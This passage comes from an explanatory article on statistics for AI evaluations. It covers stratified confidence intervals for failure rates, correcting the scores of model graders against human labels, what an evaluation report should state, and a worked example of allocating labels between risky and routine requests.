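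A simple and cautious solution is to compute a 97.5% interval for each stratum, multiply its ends by the stratum's share, and then add the lower ends together and the upper ends together. Each interval has at most a 2.5% chance of missing its stratum's true failure rate, so the chance that either misses is at most 5%. Here the unflagged stratum could contribute as much as 0.7 percentage points, and the combined interval runs from 1.5% to 2.8%. The upper end is much further from the estimate than the lower end, which is appropriate when the main uncertainty is about failures nobody has seen.

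Arawjo's software package, evalstats, reports corrected results only with at least 15 human labels, but meeting that minimum doesn't guarantee a useful interval. At a failure rate of 2%, 15 labels would contain no failures 74% of the time, so an evaluator of a fairly safe model should also check how many failures the labels contain.

### What to report

According to Arawjo, only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark papers report any statistics. In proposed guidelines, the US standards agency NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute ask evaluators to report confidence intervals and take steps to reduce the errors of model judges.

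A grader's scores need correcting even when the grader agrees closely with human raters. In Arawjo's simulations, comparisons based on uncorrected grader scores were often most likely to find a false difference when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers call "almost perfect".

An interval alone doesn't let a reader check how the evaluator spent the budget. For that, the evaluation report should also state:

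- the population, the dates, the definition of a failure and who judged it;
- whether the methods covered separate strata, estimated the same rate or served as proxies;
- each stratum's share and where it came from;
- the price, number of readings and number of failures for each method and stratum, with the pilot and main phase listed separately;
- the allocation rule, the standard deviations used in it and any minimum sample size;
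- for a grader, its version, the labelling rate for each verdict and a count of human labels by verdict;
- how the final estimate used the pilot readings, how the methods compared and which interval method the evaluator chose.

A reader can repeat the calculation from these figures. Suppose a report lists two strata, with labels costing $5 each in both. Risky requests make up 10% of traffic and had 39 failures in 350 labels, while routine requests make up 90% and had 7 failures in 650. The estimated overall failure rate is 0.10 × 11.1% + 0.90 × 1.1% = 2.1%.

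At the best allocation, W²S²/(cn²) is the same in both strata. Here it is about 2.5 times as large for routine requests as for risky ones, so the evaluator labeled too many risky requests. The formula would have assigned 253 labels to risky requests and 747 to routine ones, but the mistake raised the variance by only about 4%.
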